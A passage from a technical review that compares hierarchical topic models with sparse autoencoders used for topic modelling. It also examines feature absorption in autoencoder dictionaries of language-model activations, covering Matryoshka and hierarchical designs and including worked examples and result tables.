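TSNTM's topics were slightly more coherent than hLDA's, and it trained about 15 times as fast on 32,000 reviews. But hLDA predicted the documents much better. The perplexities aren't strictly comparable, because the neural models' are upper bounds and hLDA's are sampling estimates. Isonuma and colleagues give more weight to NPMI, the coherence measure, because it agrees better with human judgements of topics. However, prediction is at least as relevant if we want to know which tree generated the text.

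Chen and colleagues build the tree from the bottom up. Their model, nTSNTM, first uses stick-breaking to choose among the leaf topics, then finds each leaf's ancestors using a table of parent probabilities. A setting gives each topic one parent with probability close to 1. The number of topics adapts to the corpus, but it also increases with the stick-breaking parameter, which Chen and colleagues choose from six values using validation data.

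On all four test corpora, averaged over five runs, the model had higher cross-level coherence and topic uniqueness than the other tree models, but its topics were about as coherent as those of the best flat models. The tree therefore didn't make individual topics more coherent, so the case for it depends on how well it links topics across levels.

*Hierarchical Graph Topic Modeling with Topic Tree-based Transformer* (2025) uses a similar pair of recurrent networks for parents and siblings, but represents the topics in hyperbolic space. The design is meant to make documents about specific subjects put more weight on topics near the leaves of the tree.

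### Links as a transport problem

Many neural models represent words and topics as points in a shared space and link each narrow topic to the broad topics near it. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, found that this can put too many children around a few parents, which makes siblings repetitive. Their model, TraCo, chooses the links by moving weight from narrow topics to broad ones, much like the transport alignment of Fukuyama and colleagues. Each of the K narrow topics starts with a weight of 1/K, and the program looks for the plan that minimizes

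Σ (squared distance from child to parent) × (weight moved),

plus a term that makes the problem easier to solve. Each broad topic must receive a set total, which keeps the tree balanced. Under the right settings, most of the possible links carry almost no weight, so each child has a clear parent.

This balance can distort the tree. Suppose three narrow topics are about sport and one is about politics, and their two parents must receive equal weight. Each parent has to take two topics, so the sport topic closest to politics is placed under the same parent as politics. Training then pulls linked topics closer together, which makes the mistake look more natural. Unequal weights would allow a division of three and one, but the analyst doesn't know the right weights in advance.

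TraCo is also designed to keep parent and child topics from repeating each other. It predicts each document separately at every level, giving a bonus to the top words of the levels directly above and below so that the topics at the current level can concentrate on other words. The analyst chooses the number of levels and the number of topics at each.

Wu and colleagues compared TraCo with seven neural models on five corpora, averaging five runs. On papers from NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), TraCo's topic diversity was 0.824, compared with 0.632 for the next best model. It also had the best cross-level coherence and the most distinct sibling topics on every corpus. When they removed the transport method, sibling diversity on Wikipedia articles fell from 0.960 to 0.452. On computational linguistics papers, removing the bonus for words from neighbouring levels reduced parent-child diversity from 0.932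 to 0.795.

These tests show that both parts of TraCo work as designed. But the training objective pulls children toward their parents and discourages them from sharing top words, and trees with those same properties score higher on the measures. A higher score therefore doesn't show whether the tree is closer to how the corpus is organized.

It's also hard to compare scores between papers. Both papers below report cross-level coherence, and both average five runs.

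| Corpus | nTSNTM, from Chen and colleagues | nTSNTM, from Wu and colleagues | TraCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.122 | −0.089 | 0.037 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 0.113 | −0.026 | 0.167 |

The same model has a positive score in one paper and a negative score in the other. On 20 Newsgroups, nTSNTM's original score is more than three times TraCo's. Differences in vocabulary, tree size or the text used for counting words could contribute to these discrepancies. Wu and colleagues also report identical cross-level coherence for two baselines on three of the five corpora, which may be a copying error.

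TraCo also did best at classifying and clustering labelled documents. It uses the links to calculate a document's upper-level weights from its bottom-level weights, so Wu and colleagues take the good results as evidence that the links are accurate. The argument is reasonable, but the reported results are averages over all levels, which could hide a weak upper level. The labels also have only one level.

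### Why hyperbolic space suits trees

A tree with two branches at every node has 1,024 nodes ten levels below the root. If we draw it on a flat page with equal steps between levels, the nodes soon crowd together, because the circumference of a circle grows only in proportion to its radius. In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius r has circumference 2π sinh(r), which grows exponentially. At radius 10 it is about 69,000, compared with 63 on a flat page, so even nodes far from the root have room.

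The Poincaré ball represents this space inside an ordinary ball of radius one. For points u and v, the distance is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)]).

Near the edge, the terms in the denominator become very small, so points that look close together can be far apart. Take two points equally far from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other:

| Position (0 = centre, 1 = edge) | Distance from centre | Distance between the points | As a share of the route through the centre |
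|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 5.20 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 9.89 | 93% |

In a tree, every path from one branch to another passes through a common ancestor. Hyperbolic distances approximate this near the edge of the space, where the direct route is almost as long as the route through the centre. A model can therefore place a root topic near the centre, fairly close to everything, and the leaves near the edge.

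*HyperMiner* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the ordinary similarity measure in SawETM, an existing hierarchical model, with hyperbolic distance. Every topic above the bottom layer is a mixture of the topics in the layer below, with more weight on those nearby. This gives a summary hierarchy in which every broad topic has at least a weak link to every topic one layer down, so a reader gets a tree only by ignoring the weaker links.

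Xu and colleagues fitted a flat hyperbolic model in two dimensions and found words such as "new" and "does" near the centre, and "moon" and "nasa" near the edge. They explain that the central words occur alongside many others. Evenly spread words therefore end up near the centre, as they do at hLDA's root, even though they may not name general concepts.

They tested the models on four corpora with up to five layers. For coherence, they averaged only the best half of the topics. HyperMiner improved on SawETM in coherence and diversity on every corpus. The table shows how accurately a classifier could predict the labels of 20 Newsgroups posts from their topic weights:

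| Model | Two dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, ordinary space | 19.9% | 43.9% |
| Flat, hyperbolic space | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Hierarchical, ordinary space (SawETM) | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Hierarchical, hyperbolic space (HyperMiner) | 20.2% | 36.0% |

Hyperbolic space helps most when there are few dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the improvement is about half a percentage point, probably because ordinary space then has enough room too. Every flat model was more accurate than the corresponding hierarchical one, so the layers evidently didn't help represent these posts.

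Another version of HyperMiner starts from a tree of concepts in WordNet, a dictionary that records which concepts are kinds of others. Xu and colleagues assign one topic to each concept and train linked topics to stay close together. This raised clustering purity on 20 Newsgroups from 44.4% to 45.2%, but the tree's broad outline comes from WordNet rather than the corpus. The corpus still influences the words within each topic. For example, the topic for round shapes also contained "files" and "ftp", probably because "disk" is one of the concepts beneath it.

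### Importing word relations from Wikipedia

*HyHTM* (Shahid, Anand and colleagues, 2023) uses hyperbolic space differently. The method starts with word positions learned from Wikipedia, then repeatedly divides the documents by matrix factorization, much as Kuang and Park did but with ten topics per split instead of two. Before each split, it multiplies each word's weight by a number that depends on how many of the parent topic's words are its close neighbours in hyperbolic space. A word with no such neighbours gets a weight of zero and can't appear in the child topics. This ensures that the child topics are related to their parent, as measured by the word positions learned from Wikipedia.

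Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that this could work badly for text unlike Wikipedia, since "topic" and "hierarchy", for example, are related differently in scientific journals. The settings in their experiments also fix the tree at 10 topics on the first level, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third.

On eight corpora, HyHTM had higher hierarchical coherence than hLDA, TSNTM and two models based on matrix factorization. This measure resembles cross-level coherence, but the printed formula includes words that the parent and child share. A shared word is paired with itself, which gives the highest score that word can get, so copying the parent's words would raise the coherence score. HyHTM also had the highest affinity between parents and children. Without an overlap rate, we can't tell how much of either result comes from repeated words.

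They also tested how much hyperbolic space contributed, using a variant with ordinary word embeddings. CluHTM is the earlier model on which they built.

| Hierarchical coherence | 20 Newsgroups | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CluHTM | 0.127 | 0.085 |
| HyHTM with ordinary embeddings | 0.240 | 0.113 |
| HyHTM | 0.287 | 0.123 |

The variant achieved about 70% of the improvement on both corpora, so most of the gain seems to come from favouring words related to the parent. The remaining 30% doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry, because the two sets of embeddings also came from different training methods. Shahid and colleagues say they left all other steps unchanged, so the variant may still have used hyperbolic neighbours when reweighting words.

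### Good scores from different trees

None of the papers on TSNTM, nTSNTM, TraCo, HyperMiner and HyHTM claims to prove that the text determines the links between broad and narrow topics. Hyperbolic space makes a tree easier to represent, but every narrow topic has a nearest broad topic in any space, even if the corpus has no hierarchy. Similarly, TraCo's transport plan always assigns child topics to parents.

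Repeated runs could provide some evidence, but the published averages don't compare the trees from different runs. Xu and colleagues report that HyperMiner's purity on 20 Newsgroups varied by only about 0.4 percentage points across five random starts. They calculated purity from the bottom layer of topics, so the upper links could have differed in every run without directly affecting the score.

A direct test would match the narrow topics from two runs and check whether the same pairs share a parent. With six narrow topics, three under each of two parents, each run has six pairs of siblings. If the second run swaps one topic from each parent with one from the other, only two of the original six pairs remain siblings, compared with an average of 2.4 for random groups of the same size. The topics' coherence and diversity would be the same in both runs.

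## Sparse autoencoders used as topic models

Most of the models discussed so far represent a document by its word counts. Girrbach and Akata instead use its embedding, a single vector for the whole text. They argue that a sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors is already a topic model, with latents as topics and activations as the topics' weights in each document. They derive this from assumptions that leave out nested topics.

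### From many small contributions to the SAE loss

Their continuous topic model follows LDA closely, except that small vectors take the place of words. It produces an embedding x as follows:

1. Draw the document's topic weights θ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic using θ, then a direction close to that topic's central direction, and a strength from a gamma distribution (which produces positive numbers).
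4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results, and add some noise.

The derivation then makes three assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Many small contributions | ρ grows without limit while the shape parameter of the strengths shrinks to zero, and their product approaches a fixed number κ | A topic's total strength varies smoothly |
| Concentrated directions | All contributions from one topic point the same way | Each topic becomes one column of the dictionary D |
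| Independence | For given weights θ, the total strengths of different topics are independent | The overall strength separates from the topics' shares of it |

The total strength of topic k then follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and rate β, and the overall total s follows one with shape κ. Each topic's actual share of s varies around θₖ, but varies less as κ grows. Girrbach and Akata therefore take κ to be large and replace the actual shares with θ. The activations become f = sθ, and the embedding is Df plus noise with variance σ². The most probable s and θ minimize

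‖x − Df‖² / (2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ,

where the αs are the Dirichlet parameters. Setting κ and every αₖ to one removes the last two terms. Since the shares sum to one, s is the sum of the activations, and what remains is the usual SAE loss of squared error plus an L1 penalty. The constant λ in that loss equals 2σ²β, so noisier embeddings call for a heavier penalty.

### The two values of κ

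The derivation needs κ to be large at one step and equal to one at the next. We can see how much this matters by taking a document whose weights are 50% sport and 50% politics:

| κ | Standard deviation of sport's share | Chance that one topic gets over 90% | Total activation with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 points | 41% | 0 |
| 10 | 15 points | 0.2% | 9/β |
| 100 | 5 points | practically zero | 99/β |

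Replacing the shares with θ is reasonable in the bottom row, but there the penalty pulls the total activation toward 99/β instead of zero. The L1 penalty appears only in the top row, where an evenly mixed document often looks as if it had a single topic. If we set κ to one without replacing the shares, the loss gains the term Σₖ (1 − θₖ) log fₖ, which falls without limit as any activation approaches zero, so no set of activations minimizes the loss.

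One possible repair is to look for the most probable activations directly, instead of the most probable total and shares. The L1 penalty then corresponds to κ equal to the number of topics, which is large for an autoencoder with 3,072 latents. But the strength is spread over all 3,072 topics, so the share of an average topic still has a standard deviation about as large as its mean.

The prior behind the L1 penalty also implies unrealistic documents. If there are 3,072 topics and every αₖ is one, a typical document would use all the topics, and its largest topic would have a weight of about 0.3%. The most probable activations can be sparse even though typical draws from the prior are not.

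Girrbach and Akata give a separate derivation for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents per input. It drops the first assumption, so a topic can receive no contributions, which is closer to how we think of documents. Finding the most probable set of active topics would mean searching an enormous number of combinations, so they treat the encoder's choice as an approximation. The derivations show that an autoencoder and a topic model have much the same form, but not that training an autoencoder recovers the topics that produced a set of embeddings.

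### Independent topics

The independence assumption matters most for topic trees. If sport occurred in 20% of documents and hockey were independent of it, 80% of hockey documents would contain no sport, but when hockey is nested under sport, every hockey document also contains sport. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that their result is restricted to autoencoders with independent features and leave a hierarchical version to future work.

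Strictly, the assumption applies only once θ is fixed, and the Poisson draw in step 2 already guarantees it. Nesting could still enter through the distribution of θ, but a Dirichlet distribution cannot make hockey's weight depend on whether sport is present. The only dependence it creates comes from the weights summing to one, so a larger weight for one topic leaves less for the others.

The L1 penalty has the same limitation, since it penalises a given hockey activation equally whether cooking or sport is also active. An autoencoder may still learn separate sport and hockey latents if both help to reconstruct the vectors, but the penalty does not encourage them to activate together.

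### Word lists and merged topics

A latent has a direction but no words. To supply them, Girrbach and Akata freeze the trained autoencoder and fit

P(w) = 0.3 B(w) + 0.7 Σₖ θₖ P(w | k),

where θₖ is now latent k's share of the document's total activation and B is the word frequencies of the whole collection. The background term does the same job as in the model of Chemudugunta and colleagues, but its share is always 30% instead of varying between documents. The fit also gives less importance to words that occur in many documents.

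Apart from the background, this is the factorization Ω = AW with the document weights W fixed in advance. Fixing W removes the usual ambiguity, provided that no latent's weights are a combination of the others'. But the latents the autoencoder learned already determine which factorization we get. If its hockey direction includes sport, the word list for hockey will include "game", and we can't learn from fitting the words whether a narrow hockey latent would have been better.

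Thousands of latents are too many to read, so the method merges them in three steps:

1. Average the word embeddings of each latent's most probable words, using just enough words to cover 90% of its probability.
2. Divide the resulting points into the desired number of groups by k-means clustering, which looks for groups whose members lie close to their group's centre. Latents with more total activation count for more.
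3. Average the word distributions in each group, again giving more weight to latents with more activation.

For example, a hockey latent with an average weight of 0.02 and a baseball latent with an average weight of 0.01 would merge into a topic that is two thirds hockey and one third baseball. The merged topic is like a parent in a summary tree. An analyst can change the number of topics without retraining the autoencoder.

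### Tests on five text collections

Girrbach and Akata tested the method on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets, in collections of about 19,000 to 1.2 million documents. They trained an autoencoder with 3,072 latents on each collection and compared the merged topics with those of eight neural topic models. They had a language model, Phi-4, rate each topic's coherence from 0 to 100 and pick out an intruder word mixed in with five of the topic's words, where guessing would succeed 17% of the time. They measured diversity as the average distance between topics' top words in a word-embedding space.

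| Model | Intruder found, 50 topics | Intruder found, 500 topics | Coherence rating, 500 topics | Diversity, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE topic model | 54.31% | 40.49% | 71.22 | 3.57 |
| TSCTM | 44.61% | 21.68% | 17.67 | 3.70 |
| CombinedTM | 40.90% | 31.79% | 50.77 | 3.24 |
| AVITM | 38.72% | 31.08% | 59.61 | 3.13 |

The SAE topics were the most coherent at every size and second in diversity. These results depended little on the background weight, which was set to 0.3. With 50 topics, intruder detection stayed between 52% and 57% for every weight from 0.1 to 0.9.

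The SAE method leads on average partly because it did not fail on any collection. With 500 topics, CombinedTM did better than the SAE method on newsgroup posts (43% to 37%) and restaurant reviews (43% to 38%), but it did no better than guessing on film reviews and tweets.

We also can't tell how much the autoencoder contributes. Most of the competing models used only word counts, and none had the final step of merging by word embeddings. That step combines latents with similar words, which probably improves coherence. A useful comparison would be to fit LDA with 3,072 topics and merge them in the same way.

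In another test, Phi-4 judged whether the topics assigned to a document were relevant to it. The SAE method did best, but Phi-4 accepted only 38% of its topics, compared with 29% for the next best model, AVITM.

### Topic models with latents as words

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, use latents as the vocabulary of a topic model, not as topics. They run each document through the language model Gemma 2 9B and an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. For each latent, they count the tokens on which its activation exceeds the 80th percentile of its usual nonzero activations. After another language model removes irrelevant latents, such as those for grammar, they fit LDA to the counts. Each topic is a distribution over latents, and readers see descriptions of its top latents instead of a word list. They adapt two other topic models in the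 same way.

Zheng and colleagues compared topics made of words with topics made of latents by asking GPT-4.1 which of two models' topics better described a document. The latent-based version of a model beat the word-based one in 42 of 48 comparisons across eight collections. The advantage was largest for short Reddit comments, poems and stories, where it corresponds to a win rate of about 75%. GPT-4.1's rankings agreed well with those of 68 people on the two collections they judged.

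On congressional bills and Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the latent-based LDA topics closely matched ordinary LDA topics in how they were spread across documents. On the comments and poems, almost none did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these topics are new. But topics fitted to short or unusual texts may also change between runs of ordinary LDA, so the same comparison between two such runs would strengthen the case.

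Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, fitted LDA to latents from autoencoders trained on document embeddings, and compared the topics with human labels. They matched each topic to one category and measured how often a document's largest topic was the right one:

| Model | 20 Newsgroups | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|
| LDA on words | 36.7% | 51.5% |
| Best neural model | 57.7% | 55.1% |
| LDA on latents | 67.7% | 57.5% |

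Four of the five neural models used the same embeddings, so the embeddings alone don't explain the gain. But Joh and Yu averaged their results over 12 autoencoder settings from the range that had worked best on these labels, which somewhat favours their method. On Reuters news, where a story can have several labels, LDA on words scored better overall, but LDA on latents scored slightly better when every label counted equally.

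The latents that are easiest to understand are not the best for estimating topic weights. Joh and Yu had one language model label each latent and another use the label to predict which documents activated it. On 20 Newsgroups, with a dictionary of 2,048 latents, when they raised the number of active latents per document from 8 to 32, the share of latents with reliable labels fell from 35% to 14%, while the topics' accuracy rose from 56% to 66%. Keeping only the latents with reliable labels generally made the topics worse. Joh and Yu therefore estimate topic weights from all the latents, but use only those with reliable labels to describe the topics.

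Joh and Yu also tested whether larger autoencoders refine the latents of smaller ones, using linear regression to predict one autoencoder's activations from another's. On Web of Science and Reuters, predicting the smaller from the larger was consistently easier than the reverse. They caution that this isn't direct evidence of latents splitting. An autoencoder with more latents active per document records more about each document, so it should predict better even if no features are nested. The study used only the seven broad Web of Science labels, without the narrower ones, so it didn't test a hierarchy.

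### Exploring collections without topics

Some tools use the latents directly, without a topic model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) represent each document by the strongest activation of each of about 65,000 latents from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. To compare two collections, they look for latents that occur much more often in one than in the other. Asking a language model to compare the texts instead cost two to eight times as much and produced smaller verified differences.

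Jiang and colleagues also look for latents that often occur together but have unrelated labels. They planted ten artificial texts, including Croatian ones full of emojis, among 990 ordinary documents, and the method found the unusual pairings. In a large collection of web text, it linked question-and-answer latents with software latents, because much of the text came from a programming help site. Such a link belongs in a co-occurrence tree. Their measure, NPMI, is symmetric, so we couldn't use it to determine which latent in a nested pair is the parent.

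Another of their methods keeps only the latents related to a chosen property, such as tone, before clustering the documents, so the same documents can form one set of groups by tone and another by subject. As with price and body type in the car reviews, neither grouping is more correct.

### Themes and steering

Girrbach and Akata conclude from their derivation that latents are themes and not directions for steering (changing a language model's output by adding a direction to its activations). They use this to explain reports that steering with autoencoders works poorly. But the derivation only describes how an embedding might be composed. It includes no model of how vectors become text, so the effect of adding a direction doesn't follow from it. A direction could well represent a theme and also make a model write about that theme.

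Unlike them, Zheng and colleagues test steering. To steer toward a topic, they add up the directions of its latents, weighting each by its importance in the topic, and set the activation along the combined direction to a chosen strength. A language model then compared equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts and picked the one closest to the topic. For the LDA version, it chose a steered text in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the collection.

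Steering made the texts somewhat less fluent, with perplexity rising from about 6 without steering to between 11 and 20 at the greatest strength. The three greatest of the five strengths produced 80% of the successes. Directions built from all of a topic's latents also worked better than those built from its top one, five or ten. This fits Girrbach and Akata's weaker claim that single latents may be poorly suited to controlling a model. It counts against any general division between themes and steerable directions, as does Sun and colleagues' earlier finding that steering along certain dense latents changed what a model wrote about.

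### Merging latents without finding a tree

Merging 3,072 latents into 500 topics or into 50 gives a finer and a coarser description of the same collection, which looks like two levels of a tree. But k-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the latents form natural groups. Its groups at different sizes don't have to fit inside one another either. Take six latents evenly spaced along a line:

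| Number of groups | Best grouping |
|---|---|
| 2 | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} |
| 3 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} |

The middle group of the three contains one latent from each of the larger groups, so it has no single parent. Hierarchical clustering would produce a tree, but it would do that for any set of latents.

A merged topic would also pass the activation coverage test automatically. If we count it as active whenever any of its latents is, it covers all of them, even unrelated ones such as hockey and cooking. K-means groups latents with similar words, so it may well put a true parent in the same group as its children. A general sport latent would then be just another member of the merged topic, alongside hockey and baseball. Feature families also come from clustering and have a similar limitation.

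To look for a tree, we would have to return to the original latents and find pairs in which one latent fires on every document where the other does, and on many more. We could then check whether the same pairs reappear when we retrain the autoencoder from a new random start.

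## What carries over to dictionaries of language-model activations

A narrow and a broad version of a child topic could fit the word counts of the same documents equally well. The same ambiguity arises when sparse autoencoders learn nested features, and the sparsity penalty usually favours the broad version.

If a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular unit directions p and c, text that contains the child has the vector p + c. As with Leask and colleagues' blue square, rebuilding this vector takes two latents with a total activation of 2 if their directions are separate, but one latent with an activation of about 1.41 if the child's latent has the merged direction (p + c)/√2. Merging gives a smaller penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their activations, so training favours feature absorption.

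### Partial absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure and proved that the penalty favours it. Their proof also covers intermediate cases, in which the child's direction is c + δp and the parent latent fires with strength 1 − δ. The activations then add up to 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 1. But the proof lets the child's direction grow longer, and lengthening any direction lowers its activation without changing the reconstruction. If we rescale the direction to length one, the saving is smaller:

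| δ | Parent activation | Child activation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The total still falls at every step, so the conclusion holds.

Complete absorption requires the parent to be at least as strong as the child on every input. Otherwise, the merged direction would add too much of the parent, and the parent latent couldn't subtract the excess because its activation can't be negative. The same restriction applied in the hockey example, where the weight of sport could not be less than that of narrow hockey.

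Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors with four perpendicular features, using an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, as Girrbach and Akata's derivation assumes, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

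They then let the parent's strength vary. From the activations they print, we infer that the child's direction included about 0.78 of the parent's usual strength. The parent latent supplied the rest, firing at 0.22 when the parent was at full strength, at 0.12 when the parent was at 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. In another test, where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, absorption was weaker but did not disappear. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, and when the child occurred alone, its latent wrongly added about 0.3 of the parent's direction.

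### Words that start with S

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues needed features they knew to be nested. They used spelling, because a feature for the word "short" is nested under one for words that start with S. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts asking for the first letter of a word and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect each letter from the model's vectors. Then they compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for this model with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

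One latent in an early layer seemed to represent "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short". A different latent fired on variants of "short". Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing this latent affected the model's answer far more than removing any other. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the model was apparently getting the letter from that absorbed component.

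They calculated the absorption rate as a fraction of the words that the probe classified correctly. A word counted towards the rate if the letter's main latents were all at zero and one other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. All of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later reported a rate of 0.49 for a standard design with 40 active latents per token.

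The measure is conservative because it misses cases where the parent latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also relies on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues chose by inspecting examples. Spelling is only one kind of nesting, so the rate could be quite different for concepts such as fruit and apple.

Absorption also undermines activation coverage as a test for nested pairs. If "short" has fully absorbed "starts with S", the parent latent never fires with the child latent, so this truly nested pair has zero coverage. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption could help reveal hierarchies because it leaves an asymmetry. The child's dictionary direction has a positive component along the parent feature, while the weights that activate the parent latent have a negative component along the child feature. They caution that such an asymmetry could have other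 causes.

### Looking for a substitute for anchor words

The anchor words that favoured the narrow child in word counts have no clear equivalent in activations, because the entries of an activation vector don't correspond to words. Suppose that the directions p and c are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a nonzero entry where the other has a zero, so both seem to have an anchor. If we rotate the space by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which have no zeros. An autoencoder rotated in the same way has the same activations and the same loss, so the anchors come from our choice of axes, not from the features.

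Negative entries also make zeros harder to interpret. In a topic model, a word has zero expected frequency in a document only if every topic in the document gives it zero probability. Two directions with entries of 0.5 and −0.5 can cancel, so a zero in their sum doesn't mean that either direction has a zero there.

A latent's activations are never negative, and rotation doesn't change them. We could therefore require every latent to have some input on which it fires alone. That input would reveal the latent's direction, much as a pure document reveals a topic. But a nested child never occurs without its parent. If the child is also never stronger than its parent, every vector lies between the directions p and p + c, where p is the parent's direction and c is the child's. A method that looked for pure inputs would find inputs in both of those directions and return the merged child, p + c,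 instead of c.

Another approach restricts the dictionary to directions near the data. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a study of vision models, requires every dictionary direction to lie in the convex hull of the data, which means it must be a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The study shows that this gives the method a loose form of stability. In our example, though, every data point contains at least as much of p as of c, and so does every average of data points. The hull therefore can't contain c, and the rule excludes the narrow child. Repeated runs could therefore agree closely on a dictionary whose child directions all include their parents. If we subtract the average vector first, the centre of the data becomes the origin, and the rule no longer excludes any direction in which the data vary.

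Anchors in the language model's output are more promising in principle, because output scores belong to particular words regardless of which axes we use inside the model. Suppose p raises only the score of "fruit", and c raises only the score of "apple". With separate directions, each latent has an output that no other latent affects. With a merged child, both latents raise "fruit", so the parent no longer has an anchor. Requiring an anchor for every latent would select the narrow child.

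Real directions probably affect thousands of scores at once, and the layers between the directions and the scores are not linear. Zhang added parent and child directions to the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and measured the score of the parent category. The median increase was 0.0523 for both kinds of direction, so at least in that experiment, the category's name was not an output anchor for the parent.

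### Matryoshka autoencoders

If sparsity favours the merged child, a different loss might favour the separate one. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones, like Russian dolls. The first m₁ latents must rebuild the vector by themselves, the first m₂ must do so too, and so on, and the loss adds up all the errors:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

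Suppose the smallest dictionary has only the parent latent and the next one adds the child. On the vector p + c, with separate directions, the parent latent reconstructs p but misses c, so the squared error is 1. With a merged child, the parent latent is zero on this vector, so the error is 2. Both versions reconstruct the vector exactly once the child latent is available. The merged version's extra error outweighs its lower sparsity penalty unless the penalty coefficient λ is large (above about 0.63 if the penalty applies to both reconstructions).

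The remedy introduces a small bias of its own. If a fifth of the inputs containing the parent also contain the child, and we ignore sparsity, the sum of the two errors is smallest when the parent's direction tilts about 7 degrees toward the child's. This tilt lets the parent latent reconstruct part of c when the larger dictionary's latents are unavailable.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka autoencoder on a planted tree of nested features in a 20-dimensional space. A standard autoencoder absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka version matched the true directions closely, with only small overlaps between them, and its parent latents kept firing alongside their children. Both autoencoders had the correct number of latents. The Matryoshka version adjusted its penalty to match the true average number of active features, about 1.23, which an analyst with real data would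 not know.

On Gemma 2 2B, they used 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048. They compared the result with a standard design, BatchTopK, that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs. Both had an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
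| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer, but the method was better at isolating single concepts, for example when removing gender from a classifier of professions. This is strong evidence that it reduces absorption. Some absorption remained, perhaps partly because a parent and child in the same group always enter the reconstruction together, so the loss does nothing to keep them separate.

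The result is still not a tree, because nothing links a particular latent in the outer group to a parent. The analyst chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and training determines which latents go in the small ones. In the planted test, Bussmann and colleagues recovered the features, but we would need a separate procedure to recover the links.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extended Bussmann and colleagues' code to run artificial tests of an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones did not. According to Cao and colleagues, this autoencoder recovered an artificial hierarchy, with correlations within and between levels, that Matryoshka could not fully reconstruct. But when Cao and colleagues trained it on GPT-2 small, it had more absorption and splitting than an ordinary autoencoder. Its success on the artificial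 hierarchy therefore poorly predicted how it would handle first letters in a real model.

### Giving each child latent a parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links into the network. Their design starts with an ordinary autoencoder for general features, then attaches a small autoencoder to each of its latents. The computation has four steps:

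1. Keep the 32 strongest parent latents for the input.
2. For each of these parents, project the input into a space of four or eight dimensions.
3. Keep the strongest of that parent's 16 or 64 child latents.
4. Add up the directions of the active parents and children.

This follows earlier work suggesting that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a dog direction and a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A child cannot fire without its parent, so activation coverage is perfect by construction and is no longer evidence of nesting.

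The gate controls when a child latent fires, but not what its direction contains. A parent could therefore fire just strongly enough to open the gate, while the child supplied the parent's content. To discourage this, the loss includes the reconstruction error from using the parent latents alone, with a weight of 0.1. This term works like the loss on the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka autoencoder.

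Muchane and colleagues trained the network on a billion vectors from Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. The network reconstructed the vectors better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents, and showed less absorption of first letters. It also used more similar latents for translations of the same sentence. On a scale from 0 to 16, the sets of eight strongest latents for English and French differed by 8.4 on average, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

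Attaching 16 children to every parent gives the dictionary 17 times as many latents, so better reconstruction isn't evidence that the tree is right. Attaching the same small autoencoders to random groups of inputs would help show how much the parents contribute.

The examples look sensible, such as a marriage latent with children for divorce and engagement, but the gate can turn an association between two topics into a parent-child relation. A latent for the Bay Area in California has a child for Stanford, though text about Stanford's physics department need not be about the Bay Area. The number of levels and the number of children per parent are also fixed before training.

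### Tree SAE and the reconstruction condition

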